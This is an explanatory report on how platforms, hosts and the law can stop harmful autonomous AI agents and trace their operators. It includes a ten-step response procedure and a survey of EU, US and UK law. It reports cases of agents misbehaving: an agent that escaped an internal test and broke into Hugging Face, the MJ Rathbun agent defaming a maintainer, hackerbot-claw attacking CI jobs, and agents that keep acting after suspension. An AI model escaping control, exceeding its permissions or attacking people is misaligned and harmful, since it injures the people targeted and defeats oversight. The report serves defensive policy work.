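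Moltbook's agents did little to discourage the worst accounts. The ten accounts with the most harmful content produced 141,258 harmful items, about a fifth of the total. They received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, and 165 of those downvotes went to one account. A platform therefore cannot assume that agents will flag harmful posts for its moderators. The study had no comparable site where agents downvoted more, so it does not establish whether more downvotes would have reduced the abuse.

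A platform would also have to screen replies separately. About 70% of toxic comments appeared under non-toxic posts, so a system that checked only the opening post would have missed most of those comments.

The agents' instructions partly explain the lack of votes. Moltbook's general guidance recommended upvoting good posts, but the checklist that agents followed every half hour did not include this step until about 1 March. In the four days of data after it was added, the share of comments that received an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

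Limits that Moltbook's software enforced had much larger effects. In February, the site capped what new agents could do, and their first-day activity fell by 88% overnight. A filter on cryptocurrency posts initially cut them by 83%, but they returned after the site relaxed its rules. These are before-and-after comparisons on a site that was changing quickly, though few other explanations fit such a sudden drop in new agents' activity.

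## Stopping a harmful agent and finding its operator

Some harmful posts will get past every limit and check, and staff will then have to stop an agent without knowing who runs it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to do this after an AI agent broke into its systems on 11 July 2026. It contained the attack two days later, according to a timeline from the security firm Rescana. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face still did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack after escaping from an internal test.

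Although that attack was a break-in, the same order of stopping the agent first and then finding its operator makes sense for an agent that defames someone. Staff can freeze an account in minutes, but tracing an operator can take days.

### Ten steps after a report

A platform could handle a complaint about an agent as follows. Staff can take the first five steps without knowing anything about the operator.

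1. Receive the report. One complaint should be able to cover a comment, a website and a stored file, since an attack may use all three. Staff decide how urgent it is, and a personal accusation that is spreading should go ahead of a complaint about poor code.
2. Preserve the evidence before changing anything. Staff copy the post, its earlier versions, and the account's requests with their times, network addresses and credentials. They choose how long to keep the copy, perhaps 90 days unless a court or the police ask for longer.
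3. Hide the content or add a notice. Private information and plain personal attacks should disappear from view at once. If the post might be fair criticism, staff can leave it up with a notice that the target disputes it.
4. Freeze posting for a short, fixed period, such as 48 hours. Staff choose between freezing everything and freezing only text addressed to people, which would let an agent's security updates continue.
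5. Revoke access tokens and cancel scheduled jobs on the platform's own servers. An account may also have upload keys and permissions for outside apps, and missing one leaves the agent a way back in. If a person also uses the account by hand, staff can leave that person's login working.
6. Check linked accounts and hosted pages. A shared key or email address is a good reason to freeze a second account, while similar behaviour only justifies a closer look.
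7. Contact the operator, describe what the agent did, and ask them to stop the program and keep its files. If nobody answers before the freeze ends, staff can extend it.
8. Tell the model provider, if anyone knows which one it is. Staff decide how much to send. The text and the time of the post may be enough for a search, without the target's private details.
9. Restore the account, restore it with limits, or ban it. An operator who answers and changes the agent's instructions might get the account back with a hold on posts about people.
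10. Hear an appeal, with a different member of staff deciding it.

In February 2026, an agent using the GitHub account hackerbot-claw spent about 37 hours trying to break into software projects through their automated jobs. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* describes a throwaway account that had tried the same technique a month earlier. BoostSecurity linked the two accounts but also found signs that the earlier one had reused public training material. Platform staff who freeze accounts for using a similar technique could therefore freeze a student's account.

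A mistaken freeze can be expensive. Joe Thomas, who runs a countertop business in South Carolina, let an AI assistant manage his Facebook pages, and Meta's systems apparently flagged it as a hacker. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Own AI Agent Helps Businessman Sue Meta for $75,000* reports that he lost the pages for about a week and, by his own account, at least $25,000 of work. He got the pages back after a senator's office got involved. If his figure is right, he lost about $3,600 a day, so a 48-hour freeze would have cost him roughly $7,000.

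Appeals need a person to file them and a person to review them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who lose their accounts by mistake can often appeal only to AI. Agents can also write appeals. In September 2026, jaz (2026), who helps run the Welsh social media server Toot Wales, complained of "being rules-lawyered" by an agent that had tried to open an account, appealed its suspension by going through the policy's list of prohibited activities, and emailed the server's help line.

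A platform could require the operator to file the appeal and confirm it with a passkey. This would save staff from arguing with the agent and give a silent operator a reason to get in touch.

### Where the matplotlib response lost time

MJ Rathbun was active for a 59-hour stretch, including 51 hours after it published the article. Its operator left it running for six days and, as Shambaugh notes, never explained why.

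The article was discovered quickly because the agent had tagged its target. The matplotlib maintainers could also have blocked the account themselves. According to GitHub's *Organizations can now block abusive users*, a blocked user cannot comment on a project's issues and pull requests, open new ones, copy its repositories or edit its wiki. The project also gets a log of the blocked activity. But a block would not have affected the article or the agent's work elsewhere.

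Only GitHub and the operator could have done more. GitHub knew about the case by the time its spokesperson answered The Register, but none of the published reports mentions a decision to freeze the agent's account. The operator also knew, but only told the agent to be more professional, so a faster message to the operator might have changed nothing. The response lacked an account freeze that did not depend on the operator's cooperation.

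The delay seems to have caused little further damage, since Shambaugh says the agent attacked nobody else. But GitHub could not have known that in advance, and the agent had published plans to document more incidents.

### Removing the evidence or keeping it

After the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. He had already benefited from that record. The chart of the agent's 59 hours came from its public activity on GitHub, which Shambaugh has made available for download. If GitHub had deleted the account on the first day, he would have had much less evidence that the agent acted alone.

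The operator reportedly deleted the agent's virtual machine. Anyone who asks an operator to stop an agent should therefore also ask them to keep a copy of the agent's memory, instructions and conversation history. An operator with something to hide can ignore the request, but one who is just embarrassed may not realise that deleting the machine also destroys evidence in their favour.

Removal can also affect bystanders. In *GitHub Banned All CI for Our (OSS) Org*, a forum post from June 2026, a maintainer complains that potentially useful pull requests vanish when GitHub bans the people who sent them. The discussion of a rejected change may also be the only public explanation of what happened, as it was for Shambaugh.

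Keeping the article public harms the person it attacks. Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece*, published in March, warned that the attack was still online and that search engines could index it. A private copy avoids this problem and is enough for an investigation. Only the staff handling the case should have access to it, because it may contain the personal information that led them to hide the post.

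A host can also keep an article public but make it harder to find. It could add a "noindex" tag, which tells search engines not to list the page, and put a notice above the article with a link to the target's reply. Anyone following the original dispute could still read the article, but an employer searching for the target's name probably would not find it once search engines had processed the tag. This would suit a target who wants a public record, as Shambaugh did, but a target whose home address is in the article needs it hidden.

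Logs are useful only if somebody can analyze them. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it used AI agents to reconstruct what the attacker had done. The Record reports that the company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the analysis of attack commands, so it switched to an openly available model on its own machines. Staff investigating harassment might have the same trouble if a model refuses to process abusive text.

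### Why a suspended agent keeps running

When a platform suspends an agent's account, it rejects the account's requests but doesn't stop the program that sends them. That program is on another computer, where the framework continues to run the model on schedule. The model then receives an error message and may try another way to finish its task. For example, TomWikiAssist kept writing on its own blog after Wikipedia blocked it.

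After Meta suspended Thomas's pages, his assistant sent more than 100 messages on his behalf, including to politicians, lawyers, journalists and federal agencies such as the FBI, and helped prepare his lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK. Thomas said he had personally sent very few of the messages, if any. His complaint may well be justified, but an agent could use the same channels to spread a false one.

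Different companies can stop different parts of an agent:

| Who acts | What they can switch off | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The account, its tokens and jobs on the platform's servers | The program and its accounts on other sites |
| Website host | The agent's pages | The program and any copies of the pages |
| Company renting out the agent's machine | The machine | Existing posts, and the agent if the operator has a backup |
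| Model provider | The operator's access to its models | The framework, which can call another model |
| Operator | The program, its schedules and all its credentials | Existing posts, unless the operator deletes them, and other people's copies |

GitHub hosted both MJ Rathbun's account and its website, so it could have shut them down. It could not have stopped the agent's recurring tasks, which ran on the operator's virtual machine.

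Revoking credentials still matters, especially when an agent has obtained somebody else's. One of hackerbot-claw's targets was Trivy, a security scanner. SC Media reports that after someone published a malicious file in Trivy's name, its maintainers removed the file and revoked the token used to publish it. If they had only removed the file, someone could have used the token to try again.

### How to trace an operator

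An investigation usually starts with the account records, which include an email address, sign-in times and the network addresses behind each request. Paid accounts also have billing details. If a network address belongs to a cloud company, that company may know who rented the machine. The email provider may have a phone number or recovery address.

The platform can't get these records just by asking. The target or the police will usually need a court order or similar legal demand for each company, and one company's records may only point to another company. Tracing MJ Rathbun's Gmail address would have required one request to GitHub for the account's records and another to Google for the mailbox's owner, possibly in different countries. The records may be deleted before the second company replies, so it is worth asking early for them to be preserved, even if nobody has decided to sue.

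An API key, the credential an agent uses to call a model, could lead more directly to the operator because the model's provider usually bills someone for its use. But GitHub never sees the key, because the agent sends it to the provider. GitHub would have to guess the provider from the agent's writing or its claims about itself. The provider could then search its records from around the time of publication for the article's text, if it had kept them.

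Billing records may also identify the victim of a key theft instead of the agent's operator. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who stole an organisation's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other targets.

Even the right provider may hold only part of the record if the operator used several, as MJ Rathbun's did. Srinivasan (2026) points out that developers can now also combine agents from different companies into one system, and argues that policymakers should require records that make harm traceable across all of them. An operator who runs an open model at home leaves no provider records.

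According to Rescana, OpenAI found its agents by searching its own logs about a week after the break-in began. The company had a security team, detailed records and a reason to cooperate, all of which an anonymous hobbyist may lack.

Shambaugh instead publicly asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was MJ Rathbun, and offered to let the operator stay anonymous. To prove control, the operator would send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts, which an impostor couldn't do. This would confirm that the person controlled the account without revealing their name, though it would not show whether they had ordered the attack.

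He later found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them, because he did not want a witch hunt. Platforms should be just as cautious, because a crowd could misidentify the operator and target an innocent person.

### What providers and platforms do about reports

Anthropic publishes several ways to report problems, but none is well suited to an attack like the one on Shambaugh. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* covers conversations that users share publicly and text that people receive from Claude. It also invites reports of safety problems with enough detail for Anthropic to replicate them. Shambaugh had the article but not the prompt, and he did not know which model had written it.

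Anthropic's rules forbid using agents to coordinate harassment campaigns across several platforms or accounts, to evade detection with multiple accounts, or to report people in bulk. The ban on bulk reporting matters because an agent could file hundreds of false complaints to get somebody else's account frozen. After a warning, Anthropic may stop processing notices from people who often submit plainly unfounded ones. A platform needs a similar safeguard, and its staff should look at the reported post before freezing an account, however many complaints they receive.

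Model providers do ban users for misuse. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and does not say how many cases began with an outside complaint. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case described and shared information with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. The report covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and influence operations, but does not treat harassment of individuals as a separate area. This is good evidence that a provider can act against misuse, but it gives little indication of how one would respond if a volunteer reported a single defamatory article.

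GitHub also removed the account of an agent called hackerbot-claw, according to Briefly's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects*. By then, the agent had run its own code in five of the seven projects it targeted. Such an attack is easier to judge than an article about someone's character, because running unauthorised code on a project's systems breaks the rules whatever the motive.

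### Registers that link agents to people

A registry could shorten the search for an operator. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. The operator registers the agent with a third-party registry and receives a pseudonymous identifier for it. The agent shows the identifier to a platform, which can check that the identifier exists without learning the operator's name. If the agent causes harm, the platform or the target can ask the registry to trace it to a responsible person.

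The registry could also record the agent's model, its provider and what its operator has authorised it to do. A neutral third party would hold sensitive details and release them only through a legal process. The design has to work for agents that operators copy, split or merge, and for agents that exist for only a fraction of a second.

The main objection to a register of operators is privacy. The register would be valuable to hackers, and to governments looking for critics who publish through agents under a pseudonym. People who don't use agents might also have to keep proving that they are human. Hadfield and colleagues accept these risks and propose collecting little data, with clear rules on who may use it.

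Their identifiers are "pairwise", which in existing login systems means that each site receives a different one. This prevents sites from combining their records to track a person across the internet. It would also prevent GitHub and GitLab from noticing that the same agent had moved from one to the other, unless the registry told them.

In a case like Shambaugh's, a registry could have helped without revealing the operator's identity. GitHub could have asked the registry to forward an urgent message to the operator, and the registry could have suspended the agent's identifier if nobody replied. A legal process would have been necessary only if Shambaugh wanted the operator's name.

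CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes a draft United States Senate bill led by Senator Mark Warner. Paubox explains that the bill would require agent providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity and let users revoke its permissions. The bill would apply to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users, which would exclude most small wikis and social media servers. A federal standards agency would also choose or develop ways to check an agent's identity and registration, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

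Registers, like labels, do little about operators who hide their agents. They are more likely to help with careless operators, who are also the most likely to switch an agent off when someone tells them what it has done.

### Sharing reports of incidents

Platforms could recognise repeated attacks sooner if they shared reports. The AI Incident Database already accepts submissions from the public and can group similar cases under the first one, even if no newspaper has covered them. Its entry on the matplotlib case contains six reports. The database is useful for research, but adding an entry does not freeze an account.

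Researchers do not seem to have an established collection of cases of harassment by agents. In November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, online communities researcher Matias (2026) asked on Mastodon whether anyone was gathering examples. He expected both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common.

Platforms could use a private channel to share details that should not go in a public database, such as the agent's email address, signing key and recent posts. Each platform should still check what happened on its own site before acting, so that one company's mistake doesn't get somebody removed from every platform. An entry in the public database could leave out the target's name unless the target agreed to include it.

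### What the target needs

Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He recognised the agent, understood how OpenClaw worked, and had already removed his personal details from data brokers' lists. He also had several free hours that day to write a public reply. Someone without this knowledge might reasonably have feared that an obsessive person was behind the article.

Such a person needs a reporting form that includes a question about whether a program may be responsible and does not require proof. GitHub (2018) introduced a form for reporting comments, issues and pull requests, where people could attach screenshots and say whether a comment was spammy, harmful or off-topic. GitHub offered it to a project's owners, collaborators and previous contributors. A target with no connection to the project would need another way to report, as would anyone complaining about a website.

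The target also needs a way to reply where the article's readers will see it. Shambaugh replied on his own blog, which could not reach people who read only the agent's article. A notice on the article could reach them. If staff establish that a particular claim is false, they can add a correction even when the rest of the article stays up.

Search results are harder to fix. Shambaugh worried that a chatbot might repeat the agent's accusations as fact to a future employer who asked about his job application. Anthropic lets people block a web address from Claude's search results if they prove they own it. Shambaugh did not own the agent's site, so he would have had either to ask GitHub to act or to report an actual answer from Claude that repeated the claims.

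He had trouble even checking what chatbots would say, because their safety filters often ended the conversation. Two readers of his blog suggested that Claude may have stopped when it read the agent's GitHub pages, because people had filled them with the same kind of string that Wikipedia's editors used to halt TomWikiAssist. If they were right, an improvised attempt to stop the agent had also hindered the man it targeted.

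Copies can spread after the platform hides the original. *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun*, on a forum run by the security company Sysdig, reported that the article was gone but linked to a surviving copy. Retellings can also add errors. Three days after the attack, Atoms' *When Algorithms Go Rogue* (2026) claimed that the author's own assistant, called Sham, had published it on his blog.

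A platform can't remove copies from other sites, but it can give the target a short statement of its findings, with a case number and a way for other hosts to confirm it. The target can then send the statement to each site instead of proving the case again. Staff could also search their own platform for distinctive sentences from the article and review any matches, leaving up news reports that quote it.

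### Measuring the response

Several basic figures are missing from the public record of the matplotlib case:

| Measure | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| Time from publication to a report | No published account records a report |
| Time from a report to a freeze | No published account records a freeze |
| Time until the operator came forward | Six days |
| Views before removal | Unknown |
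| New attacks after the first | None, according to Shambaugh |

A platform should measure how long it takes to freeze an agent, both from the report and from the publication of the harmful post. The time from the report shows how quickly staff work, but it could be short even if the target took weeks to discover the post. Averages can also hide a few very slow cases, so the platform should publish the times for the slowest tenth separately.

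The number of views before removal is a more direct measure of harm. Suppose an article gets 1,000 views in its first hour and half as many in each hour as in the one before, for a total of about 2,000. Hiding it after one hour would prevent half of those views. Hiding it after four hours would prevent only about 125, or 6%. Real traffic is less regular, and a popular forum can send more readers days later, so a late removal may still be worthwhile.

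A platform can improve its response time by freezing every account that anyone reports, so it should also publish how many freezes it reversed, how long those users waited, and whether a person reviewed their appeals. Hadfield and colleagues propose that AI companies regularly publish figures on how their models behave in use, including misuse by customers. Those reports would be a good place to include the number of outside complaints about agents and how long the company took to act on each.

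## What the law asks of platforms and operators

Most of the controls described so far are voluntary, but the law requires a few of them. Suppose an undeclared agent publishes an article on a hosted page, falsely claiming that a private person has a conviction for fraud. Nobody read the article before it appeared, and the person loses a job because of it. The person might try to hold the operator, the platform or the model provider responsible. As of December 2026, a platform in the European Union or England risks liability if it ignores a well-founded complaint about the article, while a platform in the United States usually does not.

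### Hosting the article in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms, and EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) reproduces its articles. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for a user's illegal content if the host does not know about the content and removes it quickly after finding out. The platform would therefore not be liable when the fraud article is published. National law, usually defamation law, determines whether the article is illegal.

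The target can make the host aware that an article is illegal by sending a notice, which every host must accept electronically under Article 16. The notice must explain why the article is illegal and give its exact location. It counts as knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. An official certificate showing no convictions would probably be enough for the fraud article. MJ Rathbun's claim that Shambaugh acted out of prejudice would be much harder to settle, because the host's staff have no record of his motive to check.

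If the platform removes the article and has the account holder's contact details, Article 17 requires it to give them reasons and disclose any use of automation in the decision. The account holder can then take the dispute to an independent body, which has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases (Council of the EU, 2022). The platform pays the fees if it loses, but a user who loses does not have to reimburse the platform unless they clearly acted in bad faith. This helps people whose posts a platform removes by mistake, but gives a stubborn operator a cheap way to prolong a dispute. Small companies are exempt from this part of the law.

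Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to warn and then suspend users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content". One article by the agent would not normally meet that test, so the DSA would not require the platform to suspend the agent. Article 23 also requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who often files plainly unfounded ones. This would cover an agent that files such complaints in bulk.

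Article 8 of the DSA forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post, so no EU country could use the law to make a host read everything agents write. A court can still order the removal of a particular post. In a 2019 case against Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice allowed such orders to cover identical copies of a defamatory post and versions with essentially the same meaning.

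Under Articles 34 and 35, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess risks such as the spread of illegal content at least once a year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission placed Wikipedia and X in this group in 2023. If attacks by agents became a serious risk on such a platform, it would have to consider measures like those in the earlier sections. Missing one harmful article would be weak evidence of a breach, however, because these duties concern the platform's systems as a whole.

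### When a company's own AI makes the statement

The DSA's liability exemption protects hosts of other people's content. It does not apply when the user acts under the platform's control, and two German courts have refused to treat a company's own AI output as someone else's content.

In September 2025, the Hamburg regional court ruled against the company that runs @grok, an account on X that answers users with AI-written replies (LG Hamburg, 2025). The account had posted that a German association received state funding, which the association denied. The court ordered the company to stop making the claim. It held that the company had adopted the posts as its own by presenting them on its account, and that AI authorship made no difference.

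This reasoning fits MJ Rathbun's operator quite well, because it depends on who ran the account rather than who built the model. But the company offered no evidence that the claim was true, and the court decided without a hearing, so the order is a weak precedent.

The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), gave much fuller reasons on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had wrongly linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. The court granted most of the injunction the publishers sought, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

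Google argued that it was only summarising other websites and users could check the links. The court replied that the summaries had their own wording and structure and, most importantly, made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google could have compared the summary with those pages, but had not done so even after the publishers complained. The court therefore denied Google the DSA's exemption. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers this an ordinary case about false statements, except for its theory of liability.

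German law does not require fault for an injunction of this kind, so "nobody read it" would not help the operator of the agent in the fraud example. Damages are harder to get because they generally require at least negligence. Both rulings are interim orders from first-instance courts, and higher courts may disagree.

Neither ruling makes a platform responsible for an outside agent's article. GitHub, for example, would still count as a host of MJ Rathbun's website, but its claim to the exemption would be weaker if its own agent, Copilot, invented an accusation. The case would be more complicated if a user had given Copilot instructions, because the user and GitHub would both have contributed to the text.

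### A duty to check sensitive data first

EU data protection law can require a platform to check material before publishing it. In 2018, an unidentified person posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace falsely offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it.

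The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on 2 December 2025 that a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before they appear and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent (summarised in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23*, 2025). If neither condition is met, the marketplace must refuse to publish the advertisement unless another exception applies. It must also try to prevent other sites from copying such advertisements. The hosting exemption does not remove these duties. *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* (Korpisaari, 2026) explains that the marketplace may share responsibility for the data with the user who posted it.

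The judgment concerns advertisements, but Linklaters' *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms* argues that the same reasoning could apply to ordinary posts and to the DSA's exemption. If so, a social network might need to check consent before a user mentions a friend's relationship. The compliance company Captain Compliance reports in its blog post *The EU's Top Court Just Redrew the Lines on Social Media* that Hamburg's data protection authority favours a narrower reading, under which the necessary measures depend on the risk.

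Even the broad reading would not cover every attack. Sensitive data includes details of health, religion, political opinions and sex life. A false claim that someone was convicted of fraud falls under a separate rule on criminal records, and calling a maintainer insecure probably falls under neither rule. A target could also ask a host to erase false personal data, although the right to erasure has an exception for free expression.

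### Labels under the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure of AI use. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that a law amending the Act appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026. The law delayed other parts of the Act, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the disclosure duties still took effect on 2 August. The only relevant delay was for marking generated content. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) says that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, a deadline that has now passed.

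| Duty | Who must comply | Applies since | Effect on the fraud article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless it is obvious | Provider of the AI system | 2 August 2026 | Covers the agent's conversations more clearly than an article |
| Mark generated text so that software can recognise it | Provider of the AI system | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | The text should carry a mark |
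| Disclose that AI wrote a text informing the public about a matter of public interest | Organisation or person using the system | 2 August 2026 | Applies only if the accusation concerns a matter of public interest |

The third duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This gives operators a mild incentive to read articles before publishing them, since doing so can help them avoid the label. But the Act's definition of a user, or "deployer", excludes personal, non-professional activity, so it might not cover a hobbyist like MJ Rathbun's operator. The provider's duties would still apply.

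None of these duties requires the platform to check or remove an article. A mark would help the platform recognise AI-written text, but not judge whether it is true. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Commission has issued guidelines and that a voluntary code on marking supports the rules. Enforcement may be slow, because most member states were not on track to name their supervisory authorities by the August deadline, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). LG München I noted that the Act lets a target complain to such an authority but leaves claims over false statements to other law.

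### Section 230 in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection continues even after the target tells the service that a post is false. The platform hosting the fraud article could therefore read the target's certificate, leave the article up and still have a strong defence.

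An agent's authorship of the article makes little difference to the platform's protection under Section 230. The statute defines the other provider as a "person or entity" responsible at least in part for creating the information. If the agent chose its own subject, the operator and the model provider could each dispute whether they meet that definition, but the platform only has to show that it did not create the article itself.

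A platform may have less legal protection when the agent is its own. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that Section 230 does not protect a company whose AI turns harmless source material into a false accusation, because the company has materially contributed to what makes the text unlawful. This is persuasive because the accusation has no earlier author whom the target could sue instead.

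Courts have only begun to test the argument that a platform's AI tools could make the platform a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes *Bouck*, in which a court let claims proceed on that theory. The court had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and its ruling does not bind other courts.

### Fault when nobody read the text

A target who gets past Section 230 still has to prove fault. Under American constitutional law, a private person suing for defamation must generally show at least negligence. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Software has no state of mind for this purpose, so courts look at the people behind it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, they may ask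 whether a company was reckless in designing or deploying a model, or failed to correct it after a complaint.

OpenAI won the first developed American ruling in May 2025, in a case where ChatGPT had told a user that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* explains that the Georgia court held that, given OpenAI's warnings about errors, a reasonable reader would not take the statement as fact. The court also found no negligence, after an expert testified that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce such errors. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concludes that clear warnings and serious efforts to prevent mistakes may give developers a defence.

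The victim of the fraud article would have a better case against the operator than Walters had against OpenAI. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, points out that the only person who received the claim about Walters immediately recognised it as false. The fraud article is public and carries no warning, and its victim lost a job because of it.

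On 24 July, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) ruled differently from the Georgia court. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI repeatedly invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault against him. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had not adequately alleged damages, publication to other people or actual malice. Its motion did not rely on Section 230. Adams rejected all three arguments and distinguished Walters's case because the Georgia court had ruled only after seeing the evidence.

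Starbuck says he warned Google's legal department before the 22 statements in his claim. Adams held that these warnings could support an inference that the people responsible knew about the problem and let it continue. This is the most useful part of the ruling for anyone an agent targets, because it suggests that a clear complaint to an operator would make a later false article much harder to excuse. But at this stage Delaware requires only that a claim be reasonably conceivable, so the decision does not establish that Google did anything wrong.

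Starbuck also relies on the AI's own statements, including that it had produced falsehoods about him for 2,843,917 users and that its makers had deliberately biased it. Adams called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" but declined to dismiss it before the parties exchanged evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines the theory as a way of proving actual malice. The AI's statement that it was biased is weak evidence without company records to support it, for the same reason that Shambaugh distrusted MJ Rathbun's account of its own guidance.

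Another case may show how courts treat measurable losses. A company is seeking over $100 million, saying that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI invented a government lawsuit against it. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that a federal court sent the case back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026.

None of these cases concerned a private operator who let an agent publish on its own. A court could find it negligent to give an agent a combative personality, a website and instructions not to ask for approval. Public figures would have a harder case because they must prove actual malice, and a failure to investigate does not by itself prove recklessness. An operator who reads a draft and doubts it could therefore be in a worse position than one who never read it.

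Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend a claim by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The operator could not use that defense but could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and the target would still have to prove negligence. The rule would not affect a platform that only hosted the article.

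### Two American laws with narrow scope

The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for handling these requests. The Act covers images and video, so it would not apply to the fraud article unless the agent had added a fake intimate picture.

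California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. It would not cover an agent pursuing a personal quarrel, which has neither aim. The law also places no duty on platforms, so they would not have to search for undeclared agents.

### The United Kingdom

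The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and remove it quickly once they know about it. *AI chatbots and online regulation*, published by the regulator Ofcom, explains that AI content shared by users is user-generated content under the Act, just like posts written by people. A bot can also count as a user if it interacts with users' content and the platform does not control it, so the Act covers an outside agent's posts even if no person submitted them.

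When an offence depends on a state of mind, the Act has the platform consider the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. That could matter if an agent threatened someone. But the Act defines "illegal content" as content that amounts to a crime, and defamation is not a crime in England. Harassment is a crime, but it requires a course of conduct, normally on at least two occasions. The Act's removal duties would therefore probably not cover one false article, though they might cover a series of attacks.

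Ofcom has begun to enforce the Act against AI services. On 12 January 2026, it opened an investigation into X after people used the Grok account to create and share sexual deepfakes. The case concerns images and gives little guidance on written attacks. Ofcom (2026) also explained the limits of its powers over chatbots that talk to only one user. By January, Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms under the Act and issued six fines, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. The government has since announced further measures to protect children, but companies' existing duties still apply, as Griffiths (2026) reminded them in *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*.

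The target of the fraud article would have a stronger claim under the Defamation Act 2013, which covers England and Wales. They would have to show that the article caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation, and the lost job would help them do so.

### When the operator cannot be found

The 2013 Act also has a procedure for anonymous posts. A website has a defence if it did not post the statement itself. It loses that defence if the target cannot identify the poster and complains, and the site then fails to follow the rules. The site must normally forward the complaint to the poster within 48 hours. If the poster does not reply within five days, the site has another 48 hours to remove the post. A poster who wants the post to stay up must give the site a name and address, which the site passes on only with the poster's consent or under a court order.

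This suits an agent whose operator is not paying attention, because the article is removed if nobody replies. Nobody has to trace the operator or decide whether the article is true. A determined operator could instruct the agent to reply with invented details, so the platform would need to check the reply.

EU law has no equivalent deadline for defamation, although a host that ignores a convincing notice can become liable. German courts have also developed rules for anonymous accounts. For example, LG München I's *Haftung des Host-Providers nach Kenntniserlangung eines Fake-Accounts* (2025) concerns a host's liability after it learns of a fake account. The DSA requires online marketplaces to collect a trader's name, address and identity document before the trader can sell to consumers, but it has no such rule for people who publish articles.

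In the United States, the target of an article may be unable to hold anyone responsible. The target can sue an unnamed operator and try to trace them, but winning may not get the article removed. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), California's Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected the review site Yelp from an order to remove reviews. A lower court had found the reviews defamatory after the reviewer failed to defend the case. An English judgment may not help either, because a 2010 federal law stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments against online services that Section 230 would protect.

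The target could sue the model provider if they can identify it. But a provider with good safeguards could make the same argument about negligence that worked for OpenAI.

### How these laws affect checks before publication

In 1995, a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable as a publisher partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 to remove that risk. A platform can now hold, reject or approve an agent's post without being treated as its publisher, provided the platform does not add the unlawful claim itself. But it has the same protection if it checks nothing, so the law gives it no reason to pay for reviewers.

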